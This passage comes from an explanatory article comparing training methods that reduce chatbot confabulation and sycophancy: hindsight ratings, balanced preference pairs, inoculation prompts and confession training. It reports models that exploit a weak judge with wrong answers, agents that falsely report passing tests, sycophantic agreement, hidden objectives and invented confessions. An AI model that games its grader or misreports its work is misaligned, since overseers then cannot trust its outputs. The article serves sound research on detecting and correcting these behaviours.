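People rated the two models almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so a developer who looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest model.

Hindsight helps where raters check only a share of claims, as in the earlier example, because the outcome exposes a false promise whether or not anyone checked it. It is less effective at exposing false bad news. If a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that no television has 8K resolution, the shopper buys nothing and may never learn of the mistake. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Hindsight therefore penalizes welcome inventions more than unwelcome ones, which should counteract a lean toward good news but could eventually make a model too pessimistic. The researchers also tested a version in which the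 rater sees the full facts about every option, which would remove this difference.

How accurate the simulation must be depends on what information it has to supply. If the product list includes the fact that a television's screen is 4K, the simulator can report that. If the list omits a feature, which is the case that matters for confabulation, a simulator working from the same list has to guess. Suppose it assumes that 80% of such televisions have the feature. A model that claims the feature is present then earns shoppers an average gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, better than the 0 they get by not buying, so training rewards the made-up claim. If the simulator assumes 30%, the average is −0.4 and training discourages the claim.

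Even an inaccurate simulator could remove the bias if its guesses don't depend on what the shopper wants or what the chatbot said. If it assumes that 80% of televisions have a built-in camera, training will reward telling every shopper that a set has one, including those who hope it doesn't. Liang and colleagues make a related argument that simulation errors give the model no reason to distort its answers as long as the answers can't influence those errors. When they used Llama-2-7b itself as the simulator instead of a model ten times its size, the average gain fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But many confabulations, such as a made-up detail in a school essay, have no outcome to simulate.

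The project also reports one of the few measurements of the bias itself. TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, includes a score for how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. Llama-3-8b scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight. The changes are in the expected directions but small, and the test doesn't focus on facts that the model lacks. On four hallucination tests in the same set, average accuracy for the same three versions was 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, in order.

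### Preference data with opposite hopes

Penalties, registries and outcomes all replace or supplement people's judgments. A developer could also keep the judgments and fix the data, for example by including equal numbers of comparisons in which the user is right and in which the user is wrong. Favoring agreement would then work no better than chance, so the reward model would have to learn something about the facts.

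This kind of balance covers only the claims that users make. To cover hopes, the data would need to include each question twice, once from a user who hopes for "yes" and once from a user who hopes for "no". In the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters choose "yes" over "don't know" depends on the difference in reward between the two answers. Let this difference be *g* + *w* for tenants who hope for "yes" and *g* − *w* for tenants who hope for "no", so that *w* is the effect of the hope. If the data contain only dog owners, who hope for "yes", and raters choose "yes" 69% of the time, the reward model learns that *g* + *w* is 0.8, but *g* and *w* cannot be separated. If the data also include tenants with an allergy, who hope for "no", and raters choose "yes" for them 45% of the time, then *g* − *w* is −0.2, so *g* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.5.

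The pairs measure the raters' lean but don't remove it. A reward model that fits these votes accurately will learn a *w* of 0.5, and at the earlier β of 0.2, optimization will multiply the odds of a welcome "yes" by about 12. To remove the lean, the developer must mark the same answer as preferred in both halves of each pair, so that *g* + *w* = *g* − *w* and *w* is zero. If the preferred answer is always "yes", the chatbot will still invent answers, but regardless of what the user wants to hear. If the preferred answer is "don't know" whenever no answer is available, training will discourage both the invention and the lean.

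TruthRL, RLHS and adaptive unlearning did not train on paired questions with opposite hopes, so their results cannot show how well such pairs would work on invented facts. Training on these pairs could make a chatbot less useful if it learned to ignore users' hopes everywhere, because it should consider them when it recommends something. Fein and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models. Pairs that state the hope outright may also not cover hopes that the model infers from a user profile.

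Developers can also fix the grading instructions for AI judges, for example by telling the judge to ignore whether an answer would please the user. The wording matters because instructions that stressed supportiveness pushed models toward agreement in Meta's experiments. More broadly, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. An effect on invented facts is therefore plausible, but these results don't measure it.

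A developer who cannot clean the data can try to keep the model from learning unwanted traits from it. In inoculation prompting, each training example begins with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as flattery, and the developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The instruction already makes flattering text likely, so the model needs to change less to predict it. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with data full of sycophantic replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model's sycophancy was 94.1 without inoculation and averaged 5.6 across nine instructions. When the researchers drew at random from three instructions instead of repeating one, the score was 41.1.

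The protection can also keep a model from learning harmless traits. In another test, the training replies were malicious and entirely in capital letters. An unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% for a model protected with three instructions. Stronger protection against the malice also blocked the capitals. A model that needs to learn facts or skills from the same data could therefore lose some of them. Inoculation also did little to remove a trait that the model already had, which limits its use if the bias begins before preference training. Grant and colleagues removed existing traits more successfully with another method, which during training adds a pattern of internal activity associated with the trait.

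### Rewards for admitting faults

Some training aims to make a model report honestly on its answer without changing the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. After the model answered, a system message asked it to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it had done so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only the report's honesty. An admission could not lower the reward for the answer, so the model had no incentive to hide cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line. They note that the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026).

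Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, including making things up, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. How good this result is depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If the figure is a share of all replies, the model failed to report 5.5% of its faults if it misbehaved in 80% of replies, but 22% if it misbehaved in 20%. A model without this training might also admit many faults when asked, so measuring the benefit requires comparing the two.

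Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge. As training continued, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge scored highly, and its accuracy fell. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures. This is probably because an accurate confession was easier to produce than a false one that would convince the judge.

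Almost all the missed faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognize its mistake. A confession would therefore not reveal an invented birthday that the model mistakes for a real one. Confessions should work better when an agent falsely reports that the tests pass, since the record shows that no test ran. Invented package names may fall between these cases, since some models can usually recognize their own inventions when asked.

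Models can also invent confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that how often models admitted to traits researchers had planted varied greatly with the trait and the wording of the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless teacher also produced a specific and alarming "confession" that matched no planted trait, and the question largely determined its details. If a developer asks leading questions, a model may invent the faults the developer expects to find, which would be another case of a model inventing what the request calls for.

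Confession training might also affect a model's ordinary work because, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, it changes the same weights that produce the main answers. The paper proposes putting honest reporting in a separate component that is switched off while the model answers. The paper does, however, cite a result in favor of confession-style training, in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives in harder tests.

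OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. If a chatbot tells a dog owner that a building allows dogs, and admits only in a report to the developer that it guessed, the dog owner is no better off. The chatbot could show the admission to the user, or the developer could use admitted fabrications to build better training data. Lowering the reward for an answer whenever the model confessed would be more direct, but it would discourage confessions. Developers could also use confessions to help measure the bias, by requesting them for pairs of questions where users hope for opposite answers and comparing the admitted fabrications.

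### The signals compared

| Signal | What it corrects | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | The rate of invention; the lean only if training questions include hopes | Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% in TruthRL | Withholds some right answers and needs an answer key |
| Reward for accurate confidence | False certainty; the lean only if training questions include hopes | Calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 after right-or-wrong training | Error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks |
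| Registry check | The rate of invented names | Invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in one small model | Planted packages corrupt it, and it misses false denials |
| Ratings after the outcome | Welcome inventions that users act on, and probably the lean | Regret rate of 23%, against 64% with immediate ratings | Needs a sound simulation and misses unwelcome inventions |
| Same preferred answer for opposite hopes | The lean; also the rate if the preferred answer is "don't know" | Follows from the Bradley-Terry model | May teach a model to ignore hopes that matter |
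| Inoculation prompts | Sycophancy learned from flawed data | Sycophancy score of 5.6, against 94.1 without protection | Can block useful lessons and does little about existing traits |
| Confessions | Neither directly; they reveal inventions | Unadmitted faults in 4.4% of cases | A model cannot admit a mistake it doesn't recognize |
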